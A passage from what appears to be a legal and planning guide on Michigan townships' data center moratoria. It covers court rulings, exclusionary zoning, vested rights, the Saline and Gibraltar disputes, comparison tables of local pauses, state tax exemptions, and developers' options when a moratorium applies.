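Townships can also cite *Dan & Jan Clark, LLC v. Charter Township of Orion*, in which the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld a township's resolution in 2009. Orion Township had paused applications in one area for 120 days and then for another 180. The court reasoned that the pause was short, that it postponed decisions rather than refusing them, and that applicants could ask for a waiver. Ludington distinguished the case because Ellington's moratorium had already run for more than a year and offered no waiver. He also pointed out that the opinion was unpublished, so other Michigan courts don't have to follow it, and that it barely dealt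 with legislative equivalency.

Michigan courts don't have to follow Ludington either, since a federal judge applying state law is predicting what the state's highest court would do, so the question is still open. A six-month resolution with a waiver looks defensible, especially in state court, and is much harder to challenge than a one-year resolution without one. Boards can avoid most of the argument by adopting an ordinance through the full zoning procedure. In February 2026, Big Rapids Charter Township at least chose an ordinance for its one-year pause, according to *Michigan Moratoria*, the state page of Bommarito's tracker.

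According to the wind developer's complaint in the Ellington case, Michael Homier of Foster Swift drafted the voided moratorium. Homier now leads the firm's work for townships facing data centers. In *Townships Must Move Quickly to Protect Local Control from Data Center Pressure*, Foster Swift offers to help townships enact moratoria, comply with the Zoning Enabling Act and build "a strong administrative record".

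A developer that gets a moratorium struck down because the township adopted it in the wrong form still doesn't have permission to build. Judge Ludington declared the moratorium void almost a year after the company sued, and held that the township must consider the application under its existing ordinance. That ordinance set no deadline for a decision, and he did not decide how long the township could take.

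### Findings, scope and length

Even if a community had the power to pause and used the right form, a court may still ask why it acted and for how long. Varnum says a moratorium can work "either as a shield or as a sword". It is a shield when a community needs time to review its zoning, and a sword when the community wants to delay or discourage a project it opposes. The firm considers a narrow moratorium with clear findings easier to defend than a broad one.

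Most communities will have both motives, so a judge has to look at what officials did. Ellington Township's actions also count against it. When the court ruled, nearly 16 months after the board adopted its second moratorium, both sides agreed that the township had not amended its wind rules. An earlier 120-day pause had ended with the planning commission recommending no changes.

Most of the advice for townships is about leaving a better record than that. MSU Extension says a township should name the narrow subject its moratorium covers, give exact start and end dates, and explain how the moratorium addresses a direct and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare. It should also include findings of fact showing that the threat exists. Genoa Township's board had part of such a record when it voted for its moratorium on February 2. *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Genoa Township* (Mathews,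 2026) reports that a memo to the board listed continuous noise, lighting, vibration, and heavy demand for electricity and water as problems that the zoning ordinance did not address.

Townships can also argue that writing an ordinance takes months. Foster Swift lists 22 subjects that a data center ordinance should cover, from noise limits and backup generators to fire training and the cost of dismantling the site. Shanna Draheim of the Michigan Municipal League told Bridge Michigan that small-town officials had planned for small factories and warehouses, and had no reason to expect much else. The league has been telling those officials that "it's OK to pump the brakes". Sylvan Township's supervisor, Amanda Nimke, stated the townships' legal defense well when she said, "We clearly can't stop them, but we can control them".

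A moratorium that follows a specific application looks more like an attempt to block that project, but the timing is weaker evidence of this than developers suggest. Brian Connolly, who studies real estate at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit, a local news site, that governments naturally don't adopt moratoria until there is some threat of a land use "actually coming to town". In his view, moratoria that follow the arrival of a new land use tend to hold up, but communities get into trouble when they keep extending them.

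No Michigan statute sets how long an ordinary moratorium may last. MSU Extension expects courts to be skeptical of anything over a year, and notes that a federal appeals court accepted 182 days in 2005. It also repeats an old joke that a moratorium should be shorter than the time a lawsuit takes to reach a judge. This is sound legal advice for townships, but it means developers may spend heavily challenging a moratorium that expires before a court decides the case.

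The burden of proof falls on whoever challenges the moratorium. Dalton and Tomich cite a 2010 decision in which the Michigan Supreme Court required a challenger to show that a zoning ordinance served no reasonable governmental interest. This presumption of validity applies to ordinances, so a township that acted by resolution may not get its full benefit. MSU Extension cites a 1983 case, *Central Advertising Co. v. St. Joseph Township*, as support for the power to enact moratoria, but the court remarked in the same opinion that courts do not regard moratoria favorably.

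### The rule against exclusionary zoning

Section 207 of the Zoning Enabling Act (MCL 125.3207) limits what a community can do at the end of a moratorium, and perhaps during it. A zoning ordinance or decision may not totally prohibit a land use where there is a "demonstrated need" for it, either in the community or in the surrounding area within the state. A community may still exclude a use that is unlawful or for which it has no appropriate location.

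A developer therefore has to prove both a total prohibition and a need. Nobody has settled whether data centers meet the need requirement. Speaking to Bridge Michigan, Homier expressed the municipal side's doubt by asking whether there is a demonstrated need or whether developers are coming "because of tax breaks." Developers could counter that lawmakers would not have given tax breaks to an industry the state did not want.

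David Landry, one of the attorneys who advised Saline Township when a developer sued it in 2025, told residents that the need for a data center could arise in the surrounding area, which might reasonably include all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. A township of 2,000 can't win just by showing that its own residents have no use for a data center. But the statute fits this industry badly, because a gravel pit or a landfill mostly serves the places around it, whereas a large data center may serve customers across the country. A judge could decide that national demand for computing is not a need in Washtenaw County, or could treat a signed tenant and a request for power as enough proof of need.

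The total-prohibition requirement is hard to apply to a temporary pause. While a moratorium lasts, no one can get approval for a data center anywhere in the community. Ludington made the same observation about wind turbines in Ellington Township, although he had no exclusionary zoning claim to decide. A community can argue that pausing for six months to decide where data centers should go does not prohibit them, but that argument gets weaker with each extension.

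Permanent rules carry more legal risk than a moratorium. Kathryn Stegink, a Grand Rapids attorney, told Bridge Michigan that communities can limit noise, building height, acreage and nighttime glare, even if the limits make them unattractive to developers. But the rules can't be so strict that no data center could meet them. Michigan law may not allow an outright ban, and townships will have to explain that to residents who want one.

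### When a developer's rights vest

A vested right protects a developer from later changes in the rules, but Michigan grants it only late in a project. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a building permit did not protect its holder unless substantial work had also been done. In *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984), the Court of Appeals required the owner to have a valid building permit and to have completed substantial construction. The Supreme Court again required work of a substantial character in *Heath Township v. Sall* (1993), and preliminary steps such as plans and surveys do not count.

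The rule is harsh for data centers because developers spend so much of their money early. A developer may have bought options on land, paid engineers, reserved a place in the utility's queue and filed a complete application, and still have no protection from a new ordinance. Once a data center is lawfully operating, however, the community must let it continue, because zoning can never be retroactive, as MSU Extension explains in *Zoning and police power ordinances are not the same*.

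Michigan courts generally apply the zoning in force when they decide a case, not the zoning in force when the developer applied. A community that loses confidence in its moratorium can therefore finish its permanent rules during the lawsuit and ask the judge to apply those. However, the Court of Appeals said in *Rodney Lockwood & Co. v. City of Southfield* (1979) that judges will not apply an amendment that a community enacted in bad faith and with unjustified delay. Evidence that a community used its moratorium in bad faith may therefore matter more when the court decides which rules to apply than in the dispute over the moratorium itself.

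A developer without vested rights can still get a moratorium struck down. The trailer park developers in Lake Township had bought land and put in roads and wells, but the judges never discussed whether that was enough to give them vested rights. They invalidated the interim ordinance because the township had used the wrong procedure, so the old zoning, which allowed the park, still applied.

### The Saline Township settlement

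The best-known Michigan dispute did not involve a moratorium. Related Digital wanted to build a data center for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the 575 acres the project needed. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it.

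Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. They alleged exclusionary zoning in violation of the Michigan Constitution, and Related Digital's spokesperson called the vote an "arbitrary refusal", according to Planet Detroit. One resident, Tim Bruneau, called the lawsuit bullying by a multibillion-dollar corporation.

The township had a respectable defense. It had considered a particular site and given reasons for refusing it, and no judge had ruled that the area needed a data center. But Landry told residents that the plaintiffs had presented evidence of need. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages, and mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute. Such an outcome is "rare, but it's not impossible,"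 Lucas said, according to Planet Detroit. Even a modest chance of a judgment that large is hard for such a small township to accept.

On October 1 the board met with the planning commission and its attorneys in closed session for more than two hours, then voted 4–1 to settle. Supervisor Jim Marion cast the only no vote, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. Lucas insisted afterward that the vote did not mean the board supported the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). On October 15 the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. Judge Julia B. Owdziej signed it.

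The project could go ahead, and the township got several things in return:

| Term | Amount or effect |
|---|---|
| Farmland preservation trust | $4 million |
| Community investment fund | $2 million |
| Area fire services | $8 million |
| Neighbors' wells | Company pays for repairs if its operations run them dry |

Planet Detroit reported the payments in its account of the judgment, and WEMU reported the term on wells. The board also negotiated restrictions on how the developer could use the property. The three payments total $14 million, or 0.2% of the $7 billion at which Planet Detroit valued the project in February 2026. *A Michigan town voted against a $16B data center*, a page on the small technology site devtake, gives a higher price of $16 billion for April 2026, but it is a weak source.

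Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, tried to undo the settlement. Her attorney said the township had negotiated and signed it in secret, and she alleged that the board had broken the Open Meetings Act by not voting in public to settle. Accounts of the October 1 meeting differ on what the board voted for. The Saline Post reported that it approved the agreement, while Sheldon's *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* described a vote instructing the attorney to negotiate one. In February 2026 a judge denied Haushalter's motion to intervene. By then, she and other residents had filed a separate complaint against the township.

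The Saline Township case ended before any court decided whether there was a demonstrated need or whether the refusal was lawful. It therefore doesn't prove that Michigan communities can't refuse data centers, although developers sometimes present it that way. A judgment allowing the project came only five weeks after the refusal, which shows how much pressure an untested exclusionary zoning claim can put on a small township.

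### The Gibraltar lawsuit

Gibraltar, a city of just under 5,000 people south of Detroit, is a much better test of a moratorium. The developer Raeden wants to put a 100 MW data center in an existing building on the former McLouth Steel property, which it has agreed to buy from Cal Realty if the city approves the project. The City of Gibraltar's *Updated Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the land as zoned M-2, for medium industry. Planet Detroit reports that, according to a city fact sheet, this zoning permits a data center. Raeden filed its site plan application in February 2026, and the city council passed a one-year moratorium on March 9.

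Raeden and Cal Realty sued in federal court on August 17. They argue that the council adopted the pause specifically to block their pending application, and that nothing in the city charter allows the council to amend the zoning ordinance by resolution. They also argue that the council unlawfully excluded data centers altogether by prohibiting their "establishment and use" throughout the city. *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports these claims from quotations published by CBS News.

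By late August the city had not answered the complaint. Its administrator, Rachel Witherspoon, declined to comment on the litigation, and council members did not mention it at their next meeting. The case was then pending before Judge Robert White.

The city's weakest point is how it adopted the moratorium. If the council did act by resolution, as the developers say, its moratorium closely resembles Ellington Township's. Both paused for a year a use that the existing zoning allowed, after an application had been filed. White, who sits on the same federal court as Ludington, may find his reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The city probably can't defend the moratorium as interim zoning under section 404, because it already has a zoning ordinance.

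Gibraltar can better answer the charge that it only wanted to stop the project. Two weeks after the vote, the council approved the consultant McKenna's proposal to write data center requirements into the zoning ordinance, according to the City of Gibraltar's *Data Center FAQ* (2026). The city also had real concerns to study. The plan involves 30 to 35 diesel generators, Planet Detroit (2026) reported, and the Humbug Marsh, part of an international wildlife refuge, is across the road. About 150 people came to a town hall on the project two days after the council voted.

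Neither exclusionary zoning nor vested rights looks like a strong argument for Raeden. The pause has an end date, and no court has found a need for data centers in the area. Michigan requires substantial construction for vested rights, and a company that has only filed an application is far from meeting that requirement. Raeden's best hope is a ruling that the moratorium is void and that the city must review the site plan under the old code. Such a ruling would help Raeden more than it helped the wind developer, which needed a special land use permit, because the Zoning Enabling Act requires a community to approve a site plan that complies with its ordinance.

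Raeden says it wants that review. Its spokesperson told Planet Detroit that the lawsuit concerns a process issue and does not target the community. In March its chief operating officer, Jason Green, had said he disliked litigation and that without community support "there's no reason for us to be here". Connolly suspects that the company sued to get the city to negotiate, and that it may later amend the complaint to challenge whatever permanent rules Gibraltar adopts.

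Negotiations could also help the city. In its FAQ, Gibraltar says it can't legally ask or require Raeden to sign a community benefits agreement, a contract promising specified payments or services, though it is looking into getting written assurances. Saline Township obtained $14 million in commitments once it had been sued and could settle.

A similar lawsuit in Wixom may end sooner. Wixom Industrial One sued the city on August 7 after the council refused it a waiver from a six-month moratorium (Rajkovic, 2026, *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*). The developer accuses the city of using the company's rough site plan, for three buildings on 54 acres, to write rules that would exclude any data center. Offering a waiver helps Wixom under the Orion Township decision, but it would help less if the council never grants one. By late August the city was considering finishing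 its rules and lifting the moratorium early, which could resolve the case. Gibraltar's moratorium runs until March 2027, so it may also expire before a judge decides whether it was valid.

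## Planning a project across Michigan's differing local pauses

A developer comparing sites in Michigan may find a different moratorium at each one. Even neighboring townships can have completely different rules, according to *Can You Still Develop a Data Center in Michigan?* (2026), a video for developers by the law firm Dykema. Moratoria end on different dates and stop different approvals, and some communities are much closer than others to finishing their permanent rules.

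### How many communities have paused

WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) lists the 25 communities whose moratoria the broadcaster had confirmed as active by February 27, although its summary gives the total as "27+". It lists Dexter Township separately, as having a reported moratorium, even though the township board had voted ten days earlier.

Michigan Public published the most recent specific count, "at least 52," on June 29. In late August Dykema put the number at more than 50. More communities have adopted moratoria since June. Lansing's council voted 7–1 in July for a 182-day pause, three months after the AI company Deep Green dropped its plan for a downtown data center, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Garfield Township, near Traverse City, followed in August, and Richland and Alpena townships in November. But many of the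 six-month moratoria from the winter were due to end over the summer, so the number in force in December could be higher or lower than 52.

The moratoria cover a small part of the state. MLive reporters calculated in May that they applied to more than 1,500 square miles, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). That is less than 3% of Michigan's roughly 56,500 square miles of land. The problem for developers is larger than that share implies, because Varnum considers many of the paused communities well placed for data centers, with land, infrastructure and access to utilities.

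A township without a moratorium may still oppose a data center. Lowell Township, where Microsoft had proposed one, rejected a six-month moratorium on May 18. A day later, Meridian Township unanimously adopted a moratorium, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026), although no developer had a proposal there. Lowell's vote kept its application process open but did not approve Microsoft's project.

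### Eight moratoria compared

The table draws on WKAR's list *Michigan Moratoria* and on Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026), which summarizes seven projects and local responses. The details for Dexter come from Huhman's *Dexter Township and the Complexity of Data Centers* (2026) and from township records.

| Community | Start | Length | Form | What it pauses | What happened next |
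|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howell Township | November 20, 2025 | 6 months | Ordinance | Data center approvals, with an exception | Developer withdrew a project of about $1 billion; rules still in draft in May |
| Green Charter Township | December 9, 2025 | 1 year | Resolution | Data centers | Due to end December 9, 2026, unless the board extends it |
| Grand Blanc Township | January 21, 2026 | 1 year | Board action | Data centers | Planning commission and a consultant began work on standards |
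| Solon Township | Early February 2026 | 6 months | Extended by resolution | Zoning and building reviews for data centers and digital mining | Board extended it to February 9, 2027 |
| Hayes Township | February 10, 2026 | 180 days | Resolution | Data centers | Board planned more legal and zoning work |
| Dexter Township | February 17, 2026 | 180 days | Resolution | All requests to build and operate data centers | Extension on the board's June agenda; rules still in draft |
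| Williamstown Township | Late February 2026 | 1 year | Ordinance | Data centers | Planning commission postponed the draft rules in August |
| Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority | April 22, 2026 | 12 months | Utility board decision | Water service to data centers | Authority planned studies before making any commitments |

Moratorium lengths vary even more outside the table. Lenox Township chose four months with one possible four-month extension, and Manchester Township chose two years. Some can also end early. The ordinance from Sylvan Township (2026) expires after 180 days or when new data center rules take effect, whichever comes first. An early end helps a developer only if the project can meet the new rules.

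Developers also need to check the start date, because a board's vote and the effective date can be days apart. Lodi Township voted on February 3, but its moratorium took effect on February 11. A developer who counted 180 days from the vote would apply eight days too early. News reports and trackers give dates that differ by a day or two for several other moratoria, including Hayes Township's, so only the signed text is a safe basis for a schedule.

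A moratorium's exceptions can matter as much as its length. Opponents of the Howell project complained that an exception in the township board's moratorium was large enough to defeat its purpose, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025). The developers still withdrew after a public outcry, Planet Detroit reported. In Hayes Township, where residents worried about redevelopment of the former Big Rock Point nuclear site, the board removed an exemption from its draft moratorium before voting.

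Some moratoria also cover other parts of a data center project. Richland Township paused battery storage along with data centers, according to *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers* (Penn, 2026). A developer who plans to put batteries on a site there may need to wait for two sets of rules.

A utility can also hold up a project in a township that has no zoning moratorium. The Ypsilanti authority acted at the request of Ypsilanti Township, where officials feared that large data centers would claim water and sewer capacity before anyone had studied the effects. The extent of its pause is uncertain. Superior Township's *July 20 2026 Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes a resolution asking the authority for an "immediate moratorium" on both water and sewer service, so the April decision may have covered only water or not fully taken effect. A developer in the area needs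 written confirmation from the authority of what the pause covers and whether it is in force.

In August, Ypsilanti Township added a six-month moratorium on large utility structures. *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures* (Braddock, 2026) links the moratorium to the University of Michigan's planned supercomputing facility. Someone searching only for data center moratoria could easily miss this one.

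### Dexter Township's calendar

Dexter Township had no data center proposal when its board approved a pause on February 17. Supervisor Lonnie Scott told Huhman that projects were "popping up" quickly in the region and that a committee needed time to review the township's master plan and ordinances. The first 180 days ended on August 16, 2026, and an extension of the same length would run to February 12, 2027.

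| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 17, 2026 | 0 | Moratorium takes effect |
| March 24 | 35 | Planning commission asks for a model ordinance |
| May 12 | 84 | Draft ordinance is on the commission's agenda |
| June 16 | 119 | Extension is on the township board's agenda |
| June 23 | 126 | Commission continues its review of the draft |
| July 28 | 161 | Next scheduled commission meeting |
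| August 16 | 180 | First 180 days end |
| February 12, 2027 | 360 | An equal extension would end |

The work started slowly. Dexter Township's commission put off a full discussion in March because a committee member was absent (Dexter Township minutes, 2026). The draft was ready for discussion by the May meeting (*Planning Work Session Agenda*, 2026). After the June 23 meeting, the township said that staff, commissioners and lawyers would keep refining it "over the coming months" (*Public Participation Encouraged at Upcoming Planning Commission Meetings*, 2026).

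The July meeting left only 19 days to finish the draft, hold the required hearing and get the board's vote, so the rules were almost certainly not in force by August 16. Dexter Township's *Board of Trustees Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists an extension for discussion in June, but it is unclear whether the board adopted one. Anyone planning a project there should ask the township clerk for any signed resolution.

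Even if the moratorium lapsed, a developer would gain little. Brady Heath of the planning firm Carlisle Wortman told the commission in March that none of the township's zoning districts accommodated data centers. Heath suggested an overlay district, which adds special rules to part of the existing zoning map. Until the township adopts something like that, a developer would have to ask for a zoning change, which the board could refuse. A lapse would help much more in a place like Gibraltar, where existing zoning reportedly permits the project.

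In early 2026, developers therefore had good reason to plan for Dexter's moratorium to end in February 2027, with August 2026 as the optimistic case. Solon Township's extension to February 9, 2027, shows that this would not have been too pessimistic. Developers also needed to allow time for the application itself. If the review took six months, a project in Dexter would get a decision in August 2027, a year after the original moratorium ended.

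### When communities extend

Extensions are common because the original deadlines are short. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that six months to a year might be a "pretty tight timeline" for writing proper rules. Officials may have to revise the master plan, then decide which districts suit data centers of different sizes, and then write standards for them. Williamstown's planning commission voted 9–0 in August to postpone its draft so it could compare the text with a model from the Michigan Townships Association.

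A few communities have set limits on extending their moratoria. Genoa Township's board approved a one-time extension of six months, according to WHMI's *Genoa Township Board Extends Data Center Moratorium*. Big Rapids Charter Township allows extensions of up to six months each, but applicants can seek a waiver once the moratorium has lasted more than a year. The township also labels its measure both an ordinance and a resolution, apparently to guard against a challenge over its form.

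Other extensions have been much longer. Dundee Township had extended a 90-day moratorium by October 2025. In May 2026 its board considered another extension, from June 22, 2026, to June 22, 2027, according to unapproved minutes from Dundee Township (2026). A moratorium first set at 90 days could therefore last more than a year and a half.

Oshtemo Township, near Kalamazoo, may be next to extend its moratoria on data centers and energy storage. Its board gave initial approval on November 24 to an extension through 2027, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026). The planning commission recommended the same end date on December 3, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Planning Commission Recommends Extending Energy and Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The board's final vote is due on December 8.

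East Lansing extended its moratorium in August while preparing new zoning. Roth (2026), in *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*, reports that Mayor Erik Altmann expected the city to avoid the backlash in nearby communities by proposing strict requirements from the start. After the wait, developers there may face rules that are clearer but no easier to meet.

### What the new ordinances require

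Oakland Charter Township has finished its data center rules. It adopted Ordinance 114 on May 12, 2026, effective May 28. The ordinance allows data centers only as a special land use in the township's Research-Development district, according to Baldori Law. A developer with land in that district can apply, but one with land elsewhere in the township would first need a rezoning or a change to the ordinance.

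Draft zoning rules in Springfield Township would allow small data centers by right in some districts and make hyperscale facilities a special land use in a heavier industrial district. Clark Township's draft would reportedly ban commercial and hyperscale data centers and allow only small ones that serve another use on the same property. Clark's draft is more exposed to an exclusionary zoning claim than Oakland's ordinance, which leaves large projects at least one place to apply.

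Setbacks, the minimum distances between buildings and property lines, can make a site unusable. A developer had shown early interest in an 84-acre site in Springfield Township for two or three buildings of about 250,000 square feet each. If the site were square, a hypothetical 500-foot setback on every side would leave only about 19 acres for the buildings, roads and equipment. Three single-story buildings of that size would cover more than 17 of those acres. A developer should test a site against several possible setbacks before paying for detailed engineering.

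Noise limits need similar care because data centers run day and night. Loudoun County, Virginia, has an unusually large number of them and found that low-frequency sound bothered some neighbors who could not consciously hear it, according to *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026), a guide from the University of Michigan's Graham Sustainability Institute. An ordinance that limits only audible noise could miss part of the problem. Patterson also expects the new rules to cover stormwater, effects on wells, and construction noise.

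Howell Township's May memo, *Additional Ordinance Sections to Incorporate* (2026), explains why the township's draft rules for "High Impact Land Use" leave out two requests. It says that an application fee based on a percentage of the investment belongs in the township's fee schedule, and that a rule against asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements belongs in a separate township policy, not in zoning. Residents who object to secrecy therefore need to press the board for that policy as well as comment on the ordinance.

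New rules may not last, either. The city of Mason had one of Michigan's shortest moratoria, adopted on January 6 and lifted on February 3 after the city created a zoning district for technology projects. Residents then suspended the new ordinance with a petition, and by April the council had repealed it 4–2, leaving the city with neither the moratorium nor the district. A developer who bought land as soon as the rules passed could have lost the zoning within weeks, so it is safer to make a purchase conditional on the end of any petition or appeal.

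### Work that can continue during a moratorium

A local zoning moratorium does not usually stop a developer from negotiating for land or power, or from applying for state permits. Varnum advises developers to work in parallel on tasks such as site control, electricity contracts, environmental permits, tax incentives and early talks with officials. It warns that doing these one after another often causes avoidable delays.

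The advice makes sense for tasks with long waiting times, but it also benefits a firm that sells help with every item on the list. None of this work gives a developer vested rights in Michigan. Developers should therefore pay first for the work that is cheapest to abandon and most likely to rule out the site.

An option to buy land is usually safer than a purchase. The option should outlast the pause and any likely extension, and leave time for a local decision. A developer in Dexter who signed a six-month option in February 2026 would have had to renew it before the township had any rules. Landowners take a risk too, since a long option can tie up their property for a project that may never get approval.

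Talks with officials are most useful while the officials are still drafting an ordinance. Dexter invited residents, property owners and other interested parties to comment on its draft at public meetings. A developer can use these meetings to explain which noise limit or setback its design can meet, and neighbors can challenge those claims before officials write them into the ordinance. Private talks are riskier. In Howell Township, officials' nondisclosure agreements became one of the opponents' main grievances.

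Officials also need a work plan they can finish before the pause ends. Garfield Township first adopted a process for enacting moratoria, then used it to enact a one-year pause that put a small proposed data center on hold. *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (Milligan, 2026) reports that Supervisor Joe McManus wanted to avoid acting "haphazardly" and losing in court.

### Power contracts and environmental permits

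The Michigan Public Service Commission regulates the terms on which investor-owned utilities serve data centers. A utility can ask the commission to approve a special contract for a very large customer, and the commission can attach conditions, including protections for other customers. According to the Graham Sustainability Institute, it cannot decide where a data center goes or approve its construction. A developer can therefore have an approved power contract but no local permission to build, or the reverse.

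Developers should start power talks with utilities early because some projects are very large compared with the existing system. The Saline Township data center needs 1,400 MW, while all of Michigan's power plants had a combined capacity of just over 32,000 MW in 2024. Utilities must also show the commission each year that they have enough resources planned four years ahead. WKAR reported in February that the data centers seeking power from DTE could need as much power as six nuclear plants the size of Palisades. Developers should ask when power will be available and what they will owe if a moratorium delays the project.

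Environmental permits depend on the design, so applying too early can waste money. A developer needs state approval for pumps that can withdraw at least 70 gallons of water a minute, and that approval becomes void if the withdrawal isn't operating within 18 months. If a developer in Dexter had registered a well when the moratorium began, the approval would have expired in August 2027. If the moratorium were extended by its original length, the developer would have only six months after it ended to get local approval and build, which is probably too little time. For this permit, a developer would do better to study the water supply during the moratorium and register later.

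Backup generators can create another delay. Michigan exempts some small engines from air permits, but not if a project's total emissions exceed certain thresholds, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The developer must then get a permit for every generator on the site. The developer also needs a soil erosion permit for work that disturbs an acre or more, or that is within 500 feet of a lake or stream. It can prepare these applications during a moratorium, but a new setback or height limit could force it to redesign the site and redo some of the work.

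### The state tax exemption

Michigan's sales and use tax is 6%, so an exemption saves $60 million on $1 billion of eligible equipment. The state offers two versions. The older one, for "qualified" data centers, is meant for companies that rent space to others and requires them to earn at least 75% of their revenue from unaffiliated customers. The newer one, for "enterprise" data centers, requires the $250 million investment and 30 jobs already described.

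The enterprise exemption also has conditions that affect site choice, according to the Graham Sustainability Institute. The data center must use municipal water, meet a green building standard within three years, and get 90% of its electricity from clean sources. Environmental and business groups have disputed when the clean energy requirement should begin. Each of the 30 jobs must pay at least 150% of the regional median wage.

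The exemption's water condition makes the Ypsilanti authority's pause more serious. A developer who can't get municipal water might normally consider a well, but a project that draws water from one could lose its exemption. The condition also makes many rural sites less attractive, even where land is cheap and the township has no moratorium.

The Michigan Strategic Fund, a state development body, must certify an enterprise data center before the developer buys the equipment it wants to exempt. The fund cannot issue new certifications after December 31, 2029, so a one-year moratorium uses up about a third of the three years left at the end of 2026, although most projects could still meet the deadline. The exemption lasts until 2050, or until 2065 on a brownfield, which is land that earlier development has left contaminated or derelict. The extra 15 years are a strong reason for developers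 to consider old industrial sites, which Homier, the municipal lawyer, also considers more suitable than farmland.

Local governments keep some leverage over taxes because an enterprise data center can't combine the state exemption with a local property tax break unless every affected local government approves. Officials should be careful about relying on the revenue, because servers lose taxable value quickly. For tax purposes, new equipment counts at 60% of its installed cost in the first year but only 8% by the seventh. The institute suggests asking for a property tax guarantee and getting the developer's other commitments in writing.

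### Proposals for a statewide pause

Lawmakers from both parties introduced three House bills on February 26 to pause approvals of new enterprise data centers until April 1, 2027. One, from Representative Dylan Wegela, would stop Public Service Commission approvals, which local moratoria can't block. Wegela told WKAR that the bills would not pass easily and that the aim was to force a debate. Separate Senate bills proposed a one-year statewide moratorium.

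Neither pause had passed by late June. Republican Senator Jim Runestad argued that a pause would push lawmakers to write better rules, while Democratic Representative Joey Andrews thought it would only delay the problem. Legislative leaders in both parties were more open to regulation than to even a short ban, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (2026). Senate Democrats had proposed further rules that month, and House Democrats were preparing their own.

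Michigan's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, and any bill not passed by then dies. Even if the House pause became law before the session ended, it would last only about three months. Supporters can reintroduce their proposals in January, when a new governor takes office, so a developer planning for 2027 should allow for a possible new statewide pause but has no firm date to plan around.

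Developers also can't count on a state requirement for community benefits agreements to settle local demands. The main proposals in 2026 were for a pause or tighter regulation, and Gibraltar says it can't legally require such an agreement. For now, each community has to negotiate its own terms.

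## Choosing whether to wait, negotiate, move or sue

A developer facing a moratorium can wait for it to end, negotiate for an exemption, move the project elsewhere, or sue. Some do more than one at once. Raeden's lawsuit in Gibraltar, for example, may be an attempt to get the city to negotiate. The right choice depends largely on how much each month of delay costs and whether the community would approve the project after the moratorium ended.

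| Choice | Suits a developer who | Main cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Has no tenant yet and a cheap option on the land | Holding costs and lost income | Community extends the pause or adopts rules the project can't meet |
| Negotiate | Has a pending application or an existing site | Concessions | Officials refuse an exemption |
| Move | Has a tenant with a deadline | New land, studies and power requests | Next community adopts a pause too |
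| Sue | Has a strong claim and a site worth fighting for | Legal fees and goodwill | Ruling comes too late or brings no permit |

### Waiting for the rules

Natelli Investments chose to wait in Apex, North Carolina. In March 2026 it withdrew its application to build on farmland near the town but said it might revisit the project if Apex allowed data centers in its zoning ordinance (Bae 2026, *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now*). Mayor Pro Tem Terry Mahaffey said the company had an "aggressive timetable" that might not have fit the town's process. Withdrawing spares Natelli the cost of pursuing an application while the town works out its rules, but the company would not benefit if Apex later exempted pending applications from a new restriction.

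A developer who waits cannot control when the pause ends. On September 22, Baltimore County's council extended its moratorium by a year (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). A developer who had budgeted only for the original pause would have had to cover another year of holding costs.

The permanent rules that follow a moratorium can be worse for developers than the moratorium itself. If New Orleans adopts its proposed ban on large data centers, a hyperscale developer that has waited since January will have paid to keep a site where it can't build one.

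### Negotiating an exemption

The most useful concession is often an exemption in the moratorium. On September 21, Anne Arundel County, Maryland, voted unanimously for a 15-month moratorium instead of an outright ban and exempted expansions of existing facilities, according to *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* (Gellman, 2026). The exemption helps the owner of a site like Sandy Farms, a 109,455-square-foot data center in Severn, but not a developer with a new site.

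Developers have the best chance of getting an exemption before officials vote on a moratorium. In Oldham County, Kentucky, an early draft of the moratorium would have spared applications filed before it passed. Officials removed that provision and paused applications indefinitely, until the county had suitable regulations. A developer that had already applied for permits for a 100 MW facility then gave up the project, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm.

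An exemption may not save a project that residents strongly oppose. Citrus County, Florida, imposed a moratorium on future data centers but still had hearings scheduled for one existing proposal. The applicant withdrew it in June after a backlash from residents, and the county canceled the hearings (Espy, 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*). Developers usually have to offer something for support, such as noise limits or payments, and keeping those promises can cost far more than the negotiations.

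### Suing, and what a lawsuit leaves unsettled

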